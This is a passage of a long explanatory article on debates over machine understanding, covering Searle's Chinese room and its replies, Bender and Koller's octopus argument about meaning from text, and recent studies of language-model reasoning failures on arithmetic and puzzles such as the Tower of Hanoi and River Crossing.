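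Someone who agrees with Searle about the first two cases can still agree or disagree with him about the third, because those two cases don't show which column matters. Searle openly chose the last column. He explains in a footnote that understanding involves both having certain mental states and getting things right, and that he is concerned only with having the states, which makes his an inner-state definition. By 2010 he was describing the argument as proof that running a program is not enough for consciousness or intentionality.

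Schank used the word differently. In 1978 he explained that his program understood a story in the sense that it could build a linked causal chain of concepts representing what had happened. Anyone who inspected the program could check whether it met this process definition. In his published reply to Searle, Schank agreed that none of his programs truly understood yet. So a good part of the original disagreement was about the meaning of the word, but some of it was substantive, because Newell and Simon had claimed that computers have exactly the same kind of cognition as people, and Searle was entitled to judge them by that claim.

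Even the clear cases were disputed. Searle thought it a plain fact that thermostats have no beliefs. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended the opposite view in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He thought it was sensible to tell a child that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system even though nobody would need the system just to handle them. Since Searle and McCarthy agreed about everything a thermostat does, it is hard to see what observation could have settled their disagreement.

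Searle stipulated that the Chinese room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so his argument does not predict that a computer will perform any worse than one. Even a computer that passed every examination in Chinese literature would not count against it. In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the thought experiment partly because a program that could converse so well was still science fiction. Language models can now converse fluently in Chinese and English, but this makes Searle's argument neither stronger nor weaker.

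People on both sides have mistaken Searle's argument for a claim about what computers can do. The philosopher Paul Thagard held that self-driving cars had refuted it, but Searle never claimed that a computer couldn't steer. A sceptic makes the same mistake by citing the Chinese room as a reason to expect a language model to mistranslate a contract. In Searle's premise, "It doesn't understand Chinese" means that the words are not about anything for the computer, but the sceptic's conclusion uses it to mean that the computer will get them wrong.

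### The person and the process

Searle had already tried his argument on AI researchers at several universities. One common response, the systems reply, was that the person in the room is only part of a system that also includes the rules, notes and stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The person corresponds to a computer's processor, and supporters of strong AI need not claim that a processor understands anything by itself.

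Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story is about a hamburger. He argued that if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of the person and no process inside them can understand it either. McCarthy rejected this, naming the person Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. He agreed that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese but held that Jekyll does, as long as the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. Such differences in ability between a process and whatever carries it out are common. A program can sort a list on a processor that has no instruction for sorting. The philosopher Jack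 Copeland gave a human example, in which parts of the brain solve tensor equations so that somebody can catch a cricket ball, though most cricketers couldn't solve one on paper.

Suppose someone asks the system Searle has memorised, in Chinese, how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and whether it understands Chinese. Its answers will depend on the program, not on Searle's height or breakfast. It may well answer that it understands Chinese perfectly, while Searle says in English that he doesn't. The philosopher David Cole concluded that if anyone understands Chinese here, it is somebody other than Searle. This doesn't prove that somebody else exists, since an actor can answer questions in character without creating a second person. But it does make Searle's ignorance of Chinese look like poor evidence about whether the system understands it.

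Searle objected that the systems reply begs the question by assuming without argument that the system must understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane made the same charge against Searle, whose argument in effect just denies AI's central thesis that thinking is the manipulation of formal symbols. Both charges are fair against some versions of the arguments. To say that the room understands *because* it answers correctly is to assume a performance definition, and to deny that it can *because* it only manipulates symbols is to assume the third premise. But a modest version of the systems reply claims only that Searle's failure to understand leaves open whether the system does. This version assumes neither side's conclusion and seems correct. It means that the room does not establish the third premise, which could still be true.

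Searle also relied on intuition. He found it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the person alone did not. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared this to waving a magnet in a dark room and concluding, because no light appears, that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The experimenter is wrong because the magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible. An intuition about a man with a rulebook may be just as unreliable, since the real calculation would take him thousands of years per word.

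### Cameras, neurons and water pipes

Supporters of the robot reply grant that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is. They would put the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle pointed out that they thereby concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the legs. He doesn't know this, and just has more symbols to match.

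Whether this works depends on what gives a symbol its meaning. If a symbol means *hamburger* because it has the right causal connection to hamburgers, nobody inside the robot needs to know about the connection. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this view in 1980, and objected that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection. If meaning requires somebody to be conscious of it, a camera won't help. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that symbols did need connections to the world, but that even a robot with such connections might lack the feeling of understanding. (Whether text alone could provide enough of a connection is the subject of the next section.)

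The brain-simulator reply replaces Schank's script with a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain while she reads the story. On this view, if the computer doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how she does. In response, Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in her brain. Water flows in the same pattern as her neurons fire, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything. He held that a simulation copies the brain's pattern of activity but not its power to produce understanding, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

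But some simulations produce the real thing, as when a phone simulating a pocket calculator gives real sums. Robert Wilensky, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the whole dispute depended on what kind of process understanding is. If it is a physical process like rain or digestion, a program can only imitate it, but if it is a logical process, anything that preserves the logic will understand. Searle took the first view and compared understanding to photosynthesis and the production of milk, but his water-pipe example convinces only people who already lean toward that view.

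His view also has a strange consequence, which the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described in 1980. If a person's neurons were replaced, a few at a time, with chips that responded to every input exactly as the neurons had, the person would go on talking as before but, on his view, would eventually stop meaning anything by the words. It is hard to say when this would happen or how anyone would find out, since the person would still say that nothing had changed.

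### What could refute Searle?

Searle said that machines can obviously think, because people are machines. He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one would think too, and that different materials might also work, as they might in Martians. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that a brain counts as one because it fits the description of some program. He denied only that anything could understand *solely* because it was running the right program. When critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever else was needed, he didn't object, but said that this was no longer the thesis he had set out to attack.

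This conclusion is weaker than "zero". Even if a program is not enough by itself, a computer is also a physical object, and its hardware might supply what the program lacks. To show that a computer understands nothing, Searle has to show that its hardware lacks what he called the causal powers of the brain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out a 1990 version of the argument, in which he added the premise that brains cause minds. He inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's. This is true but uninformative. An aeroplane needs a bird's power to get off the ground, but it doesn't need feathers. Searle did not say which of the brain's powers produce understanding, so nobody can check whether silicon has them.

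Searle called this an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with some chemistry other than chlorophyll's. But a botanist can test for photosynthesis by looking for the sugar it produces. Searle ruled out the equivalent test for understanding by stipulating that the room's answers were perfect. He admitted that if a robot behaved just like a person over a wide enough range, people would find it irresistible to attribute mental states to it. He thought they should stop once they learnt that it was running a program, so nothing the robot did or said afterwards could change that conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rorty complained that the brain's secret powers would retreat further out of sight each time somebody proposed a new model of how the brain worked.

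Critics also asked how Searle knew that other people understood anything, if not by their behaviour. He replied that the issue was what he was attributing to people when he said they understood, not how he knew they did. That is a reasonable answer to a question about what "understanding" means, but it doesn't help anyone check whether he was right about a particular computer.

A scientific theory might count against Searle's view, even though behaviour can't. Suppose neuroscientists found that a brain understands a sentence when it processes information in a certain pattern, and that its chemistry matters only because it carries out that pattern. Searle's comparison with digestion would then look wrong, and a computer running the same pattern would be a good candidate for understanding. But he could still reply that they had found only what accompanies understanding in brains, and the 1980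 paper doesn't specify any finding that would rule this reply out.

### Philosophers and language models

In the PhilPapers survey of late 2020, about 1,000 professional philosophers answered a question about whether the Chinese room understands. Of these, 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand" and 18 per cent towards "understands". The survey took place two years before ChatGPT's release, and the answer choices left "understands" undefined. Far fewer respondents, 27 per cent, rejected the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards it.

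*Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. It uses a different thought experiment to argue that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" stops these models from connecting words to definite concepts, and so from understanding their own dialogues. Nissani calls the dialogues "amazingly fluent", so, as with Searle's room, better conversation would not count against the argument. Unlike Searle's argument, this one assumes current designs and training methods, so it might not apply to a new kind of model.

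*Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) takes Searle's subject to be the internal, subjective side of understanding, and connects his argument to the old problem of whether anyone else has a mind. This reading fits his footnote, and it means that measurements of how often a model makes things up don't bear on his claim. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* also faults his critics, because the main replies dispute who or what in the room understands without defining understanding. Searle can therefore always answer that whatever they have found is not *real* understanding. Stevenson associated this use of "real" with persuasive definitions.

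Asking the model whether it understands doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and then, when the questioner brought up Searle, that it didn't truly understand meaning. Neither answer is good evidence, because ChatGPT learnt from text in which people say that they understand English and philosophers say that computers don't.

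## Meaning: whether a system trained on text can learn it

Searle's argument covers every program, however it was made. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued more narrowly that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They thought it was hype when researchers and journalists wrote that language models "understand" or "comprehend" what they read. They didn't rule out a machine that understands language, and they allowed that one might learn meaning from text combined with other data.

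### The argument and the octopus

By "form" Bender and Koller meant any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the lips. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a set of pairs, each matching an expression with a communicative intent it can serve. A communicative intent is something a person wants to convey or bring about by using an expression. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window to be open, and a listener understands the sentence by working out that intent. A language model's training data contain expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller concluded that the model cannot learn meaning in this sense, even in principle.

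They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus that cannot see either island taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

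The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it repeats what B used to say to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller held that she supplies all the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has no idea what she means. Its reply would expose it, but the bear eats A before she notices.

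### Learning what the data leave out

The argument has a gap, because learning often means working out something that is not in the data. In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to astronomers, who developed theories of the planets from observation alone. Many theories fit the same observations, and scientists prefer the simpler ones. The octopus could likewise choose the simplest theory of life above water that explains the messages. Guerzhoy grants that the octopus can't run experiments, at least until it joins the conversation, and that this may slow it down.

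If this kind of inference counts as learning, only evidence can show how much a reader can infer about people's intents from text. If it doesn't count, because knowing a meaning requires the learner's own contact with coconuts and bears, the conclusion is true by definition. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes the paper as arguing the latter, that systems dealing with form alone do not understand meaning "by definition".

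In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill and colleagues studied mathematically whether meaning can be inferred from form. Their learner sees only expressions in a formal language, but may ask whether two of them have the same value in a given context. These queries stand in for assertions in ordinary text, such as "three plus five equals eight". If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out which expressions mean the same. If values change with context, as the value of *x* does in a computer program, then for some languages no learning procedure can succeed. The first result doesn't prove that a model can learn English, because the reference of words like "I" and "here" depends on context. But it does show that having only form in the data doesn't by itself rule out learning about meaning.

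### The bear and the sum

Searle stipulated that his room's answers were perfect, but Bender and Koller's octopus eventually fails to pass as a person. Their argument is more useful because it implies that a model trained on text will fail at particular tasks. They tried two such tasks on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller told GPT-2 that a bear was chasing them, that they had only some sticks, and that they needed help. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A more elaborate prompt produced nothing more useful. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". From its five attempts, they concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

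The arithmetic prediction had failed before the paper was presented in July 2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May, was over ten times larger than any earlier neural network and learnt from internet text, according to *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI reported that after seeing some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem and about 80 per cent of three-digit ones. It solved only about a quarter of the four-digit problems, so it had not learnt a fully general method. But it hadn't just memorised the sums. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found fewer than 1 per cent of them.

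Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller overlooked inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to learn some patterns over others. Memorising every three-digit sum takes about a million entries, while a rule for carrying digits takes a few lines, so a system that favours compact solutions is more likely to learn the rule.

The bear prompt is no longer difficult. A current model will typically tell the writer not to run, to back away slowly and to hold up the sticks to look bigger. When MakeUseOf's *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness* asked ChatGPT about bears and wolves, it was already recommending staying calm, not running and looking big. But ChatGPT is not a pure language model, because OpenAI also trained it on people's ratings of its answers, so GPT-3's arithmetic is the cleaner refutation.

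*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) tested whether a machine would give itself away. Interrogators who knew they might be talking to a machine talked to one partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was a person. They took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time, real people 67 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 22 per cent. The octopus had an easier task because A, unlike these interrogators, did not suspect that the partner might be a machine.

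### Would success have counted?

Bender and Koller had already answered people who pointed to good results. In their view, BERT, a Google model that did well on tests of language understanding, had probably learnt something about meaning, but only an incomplete reflection of it, like the one found in grammar. They argued that when the octopus's replies made sense, it was because A had made sense of them. On this view, good answers are weak evidence that a model has learnt meaning, so GPT-2's bad answers are also weak evidence that it hasn't.

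Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, read the scenarios as illustrations of the argument, not as diagnostic tests. That reading fits the octopus scenario, but the remark about "any pure LM" is still a forecast, and it was wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) changes the story so that the islanders may never notice the switch. The octopus's messages could be sensible in every situation and still lack intrinsic meaning, because the octopus does not and cannot assign any meaning to them. No model's performance can refute this version of the argument, and it gives no reason to expect a model to perform badly.

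Bender and Koller could fairly say that later models had an advantage the octopus lacked. The octopus heard only two people chatting, while GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the web, where many people have written about surviving bear attacks. A good answer to the bear question might only recombine that advice. This is a reason to test models on problems nobody has written about, and the three-digit sums come close.

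### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors gave the argument its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means involving chance. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has seen in training, based on how likely those forms are to go together, without reference to meaning. Much of their paper is about harm to people. The University of Gothenburg's *A parrot and an octopus* lists concerns that researchers have raised about such models, including biased data, environmental costs, and the position of communities that cannot afford the technology, none of which depends on whether a model understands anything.

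The "stochastic parrot" slogan adds two claims to the octopus argument. The first is that readers are so used to inferring a writer's intent that they do it even when there was no writer. This is well supported, since people confided in ELIZA. The second is that a model stitches together pieces of text it has seen, and whether this is true depends on how long the pieces are. If a piece can be a single token, every possible text consists of pieces the model has seen, including texts that contain a new proof. If the pieces are whole phrases or sentences, the claim is testable.

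In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested how original the text from GPT-2 and some smaller models was. Short runs of words were less original in the models' text than in human text, but the structure of whole sentences was at least as original. The models sometimes copied long passages, a few of them more than 1,000 words. The word "parrot" therefore fits some of the models' output but not most of it.

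The term "stochastic parrot" is loose enough to be applied to people too. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". If he meant that people also learn patterns from what they hear, he was right, but it doesn't follow that a model does everything else a person does with language.

### Other definitions of meaning

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects that critics of language models use "understanding" and "meaning" carelessly. The paper grants that the octopus could not recognise a bear, since the octopus lives in a world of text, but doubts that this would stop it from saying something reasonably creative about using sticks against one. Recognising a bear and giving advice about bears are different abilities, and the question of whether somebody knows what "bear" means may be about either.

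Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defined meaning by conceptual role in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). On this definition, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts in the same mind. For example, people understand "perpetual motion machine" although none has ever existed. Piantadosi and Hill argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this sense. They added that nobody can settle the question from a model's training data or design, because the answer depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another. This contradicts Bender and Koller, who based their answer on the training data.

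Borchmann (2025) makes a similar argument in *Language Models Model Language*, following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak. To use the word "justice" correctly, a model needs to master the word's connections with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words, and Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether this amounts to human-like understanding. But Mańczak also held that definitions would be circular unless people took the meaning of some words as given.

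The American science writer Martin Gardner asked how anyone could explain "left" to distant aliens by radio, without referring to an object that both sides could see. Descriptions such as "the side opposite the right" don't help, because they would be just as true in a mirror. The problem can be solved only because certain radioactive decays favour one direction, as physicists discovered in the 1950s, so the aliens could run the experiment. A system limited to text could know all this and still be unable to point left. It knows what "left" means if meaning is conceptual role, but not by Bender and Koller's definition. People who disagree about which definition is right can still agree about what the system is able to do.

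In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen addressed reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. They drew on a philosophical tradition that holds that a word's reference depends on its history in a community as well as on what the speaker knows. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had picked it up from people whose use of it led back to the trees. A language model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's words might inherit their reference in the same way.

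This reply needs an account of what makes somebody a member of the community. A parrot that has learnt to squawk "elm" probably isn't referring to trees, and it is debatable whether a model is more like the parrot or more like Putnam. Inherited reference also doesn't affect how well a model performs. If models do inherit reference, "bear" referred to bears in GPT-2's useless answers just as it does in a good one. Inherited reference also doesn't provide the communicative intents that Bender and Koller asked for.

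### Looking inside

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in *Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models* (2023) that it was too early to draw conclusions either way. In Pavlick's view, neither test scores nor the training method can settle whether a model is a plausible account of human language understanding, so researchers have to find out what the model represents internally and how it uses those representations. This replaces definitions of understanding based on performance or training with one based on internal process.

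In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of games of the board game Othello, written only as lists of moves like "D3, C5". They gave it neither the rules nor a description of the board, but it learnt to continue games with legal moves more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

They then trained small programs, called probes, to read particular facts from the model's internal activity. For nearly every square, the probes could identify whether it was empty or which colour of disc was on it. A probe might detect a pattern that the model doesn't use, so the researchers changed the internal activity to match a different board. The model's next moves then mostly fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

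The model is in much the same position as the octopus. It received only messages, yet it developed and used something that corresponds to the situation the messages were about. That counts heavily against the idea that a system can learn only surface patterns from form alone. But an Othello board is small and regular, with 64 squares, and the legal moves depend on it completely, while bears and coconuts affect what people write much less regularly.

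Philosophers also disagree about whether such a match makes a model's internal states *about* the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that the match isn't enough, and that the system must also use it in a way that explains why it succeeds at a task. The Othello experiment meets that condition for legal moves. The condition is harder to meet for claims about the real world, because a model limited to text seems to have only textual tasks to succeed at.

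### A divided field, and models that see and act

Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in language processing for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand natural language "in some non-trivial sense", and left respondents to interpret "non-trivial" for themselves. Of the 327 respondents in the main sample, 51 per cent agreed. When asked about a model that also had access to images and to data from sensors and machinery, 67 per cent agreed. At least some of those who doubted that a text-only model could understand language therefore thought that a machine with other kinds of data could.

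Many current systems are no longer limited to text. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that the term "large language model" now often covers models that process images as well as text, and that agents built on them can observe the effects of their actions and adapt. Bender and Koller's conclusion does not apply to such systems as it stands, because they defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They wrote that a machine could conceivably learn meaning from form together with other data, to the extent that those data represent communicative intent.

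Images would help the octopus learn what a coconut looks like, and connecting pictures with words may take surprisingly little learning. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Jack Merullo, Pavlick and colleagues took a network that processes images and a language model trained on text, left both unchanged, and trained only a simple linear conversion between them. The language model could then describe pictures, so its knowledge of words must already have been organised in a way that roughly matched how things look.

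A photograph of a coconut still doesn't show what anybody intends by the word, but feedback comes closer to showing intent. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they are partly recording whether it did what they wanted. When a developer trains an agent to repair software, the agent receives a request, changes the code and learns whether the tests pass. Bender and Koller had considered a similar case, using a model trained on Java code as another example of form without meaning. Readers pointed out that such code often includes tests that specify what a program should output, and Bender and Koller accepted that a learner able to interpret those tests would have partial access to meaning.

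A critic could answer that images, ratings and test results all reach the model as numbers, so it has only received more form. Searle said much the same about the robot's camera. But if no kind of input could make a difference, training on text is not the problem, and the critic needs Searle's argument about programs instead of Bender and Koller's argument about data.

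## Reasoning: puzzle failures and pattern matching in language models

Reasoning in language models is easier to test than meaning, because researchers can check the answer to a sum or a puzzle. Since 2024, researchers have found simple problems that strong models got wrong, and some have concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. Most of them were writing about current models, so they claim less than Lucas or Searle did. Their conclusions become arguments that machines can never reason only when somebody treats the failures as permanent.

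### Four definitions in use

People who disagree about whether models reason may have any of these in mind:

1. Drawing valid conclusions by rules. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, define reasoning as producing a series of steps that are consistent with one another, break no rules and lead from the starting point to the goal.
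2. Solving unfamiliar problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, define it as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, which excludes remembered solutions.
3. Reaching the right answer for the right cause. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that can call on image tools while answering a question. The models often called a tool and then made no use of what it returned, so even a correct answer did not come from the evidence they had asked for.
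4. Producing intermediate steps, as a model does when it writes out its working before it answers.

A single system can meet some of these definitions and fail others. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by a small model, Qwen3-4B, at the seven-disk puzzle, which needs 127 moves. The model made 22 legal moves, put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, continued, and at move 63 output that every disk had reached the target peg. It produced many intermediate steps, but the sequence was not valid. A ten-line program written for the puzzle never makes an illegal move but can't solve anything else, so it meets the first definition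 and fails the second.

*From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) rejects the fourth definition. It argues that reasoning never occurs in the model, because the model settles on an answer at once and then writes a "hindsight explanation" for the reader. That may be true of easy questions, but if it were true in general, leaving out the steps would never make the answers worse. Højer, who is also a sceptic, accepts in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) that longer working improves test scores, and cites an experiment in which even invalid steps helped on certain tasks. So the steps can affect the answer, though not always in the way they appear to.

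### Kiwis and inflation

Mirzadeh and colleagues, nearly all of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. They suspected that some of its test questions were in the models' training data. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each.

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. The best models' scores hardly changed. Critics objected that the researchers had used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the declines were not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

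Two other changes had larger effects. One was making a problem longer, for instance by adding a discount to a question about the price of a phone call. The other was adding a clause that didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted five and answered 185.

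| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The irrelevant clause is a good test because a model that has learnt the shortcut of turning every number into an operation will go wrong, and many did. But some of the questions are odd. One asks what a shopper should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year", and o1-preview wrongly took off 10 per cent. School problems rarely include pointless facts, so a child might also assume that the clause was there for a reason. The researchers expected that a pupil who really understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names, but only a test on pupils could confirm that.

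Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models are not capable of "genuine" logical reasoning. This is the kind of adjective Stevenson warned about, though they did state their definition openly. They also predicted that more training data would not help, because training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause made it slightly better at those problems and worse at problems with two. But Phi-3.5 is a small model, and their own results included a counterexample. Extra relevant clauses did not hurt o1-preview's performance at all, and they thought better training data and methods might be the reason.

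### Taller towers

A second, overlapping team at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four: the Tower of Hanoi, a block-stacking puzzle, Checker Jumping (in which two rows of counters swap places by sliding and jumping) and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move.

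Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but the models began to fail at seven or eight (127 or 255 moves). Close to the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, made no real difference.

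The River Crossing result is the best evidence in the paper for pattern matching. Claude failed the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can be arranged in 2⁷ = 128 ways, many of which break the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle on the web, whereas the Tower of Hanoi is often taught in programming courses. If so, a puzzle's difficulty for a model depended more on how familiar the puzzle was than on its size.

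### Limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen (2025) replied within the month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the models had reached their output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes around 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, while Claude and DeepSeek had a limit of 64,000. But the collapse came on a much smaller puzzle, for which the list takes about 2,500 tokens. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen had assumed that models repeat the whole list at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks. After readers corrected this, Lawsen argued instead that models were shortening their answers to keep them from getting too long, a reason given in some outputs.

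Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight disks, the first illegal move came after only about 40 of the 255 moves needed. This answer is strong because a model that stops early to save space would leave a short list of legal moves rather than make an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports no cut-off answers in its own Tower of Hanoi test.

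Lawsen correctly pointed out a more embarrassing error. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which is impossible. The team has since dropped those sizes, and notes that most models were already failing at three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking for the moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are probably in the training data, so the models may be recalling them. They compared writing a program to using software in an exam on integration, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. They also cited the Chinese room to show that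 somebody can use a tool without understanding the problem.

The exam comparison is fair if everyone accepts a process definition. Under a performance definition, a system that writes and runs a correct program has solved the puzzle. The Chinese room argument doesn't support either side, because Searle would have denied understanding even to a model that moved 100 disks without error.

Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that cannot reliably follow steps itself could be expected to write complex code. Later models do write complex code, whether or not they can reliably follow such steps themselves.

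### What a small error rate does

Utsho and colleagues expected genuine reasoning to get gradually worse as puzzles grow, and pattern matching to collapse suddenly. By their own formula, a model that gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes a puzzle of *L* moves with probability *p* to the power *L*. With *p* = 0.99, that is 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven, 8 per cent for eight and 0.6 per cent for nine, since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A person who reasoned through the puzzle but slipped on one move in a hundred would fail at the same rate, so a sudden collapse is weak evidence of pattern matching.

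Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes it. The model still collapsed at eight disks, which rules out sampling as the cause, but a model can make mistakes without it. The error rate is a worse explanation for River Crossing, because a model that is right on 99 per cent of moves should get through 11 moves in about nine attempts out of ten.

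Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, treated the errors as an engineering problem. They split the 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to a separate call to a small language model. They repeated each call until one answer was *k* votes ahead, and threw out responses with warning signs such as bad formatting. If there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

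1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, about one vote in 96 million goes wrong, so the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 99 per cent. Without voting, it is practically zero. The real system finished with no errors. People had decided how to split up the task, so the system only had to carry out their plan, and Meyerson and colleagues left open whether this counted as reasoning.

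Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that most moves in Checker Jumping were easy, but that the models kept giving the same wrong answer on a few. To fix this, they had the model work out several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. Given the strategy but no outside tools, GPT-5.2 then solved the puzzle with 17 counters on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent of attempts. The accuracy of the 2025 models had collapsed at four counters on each side, which takes 24 moves.

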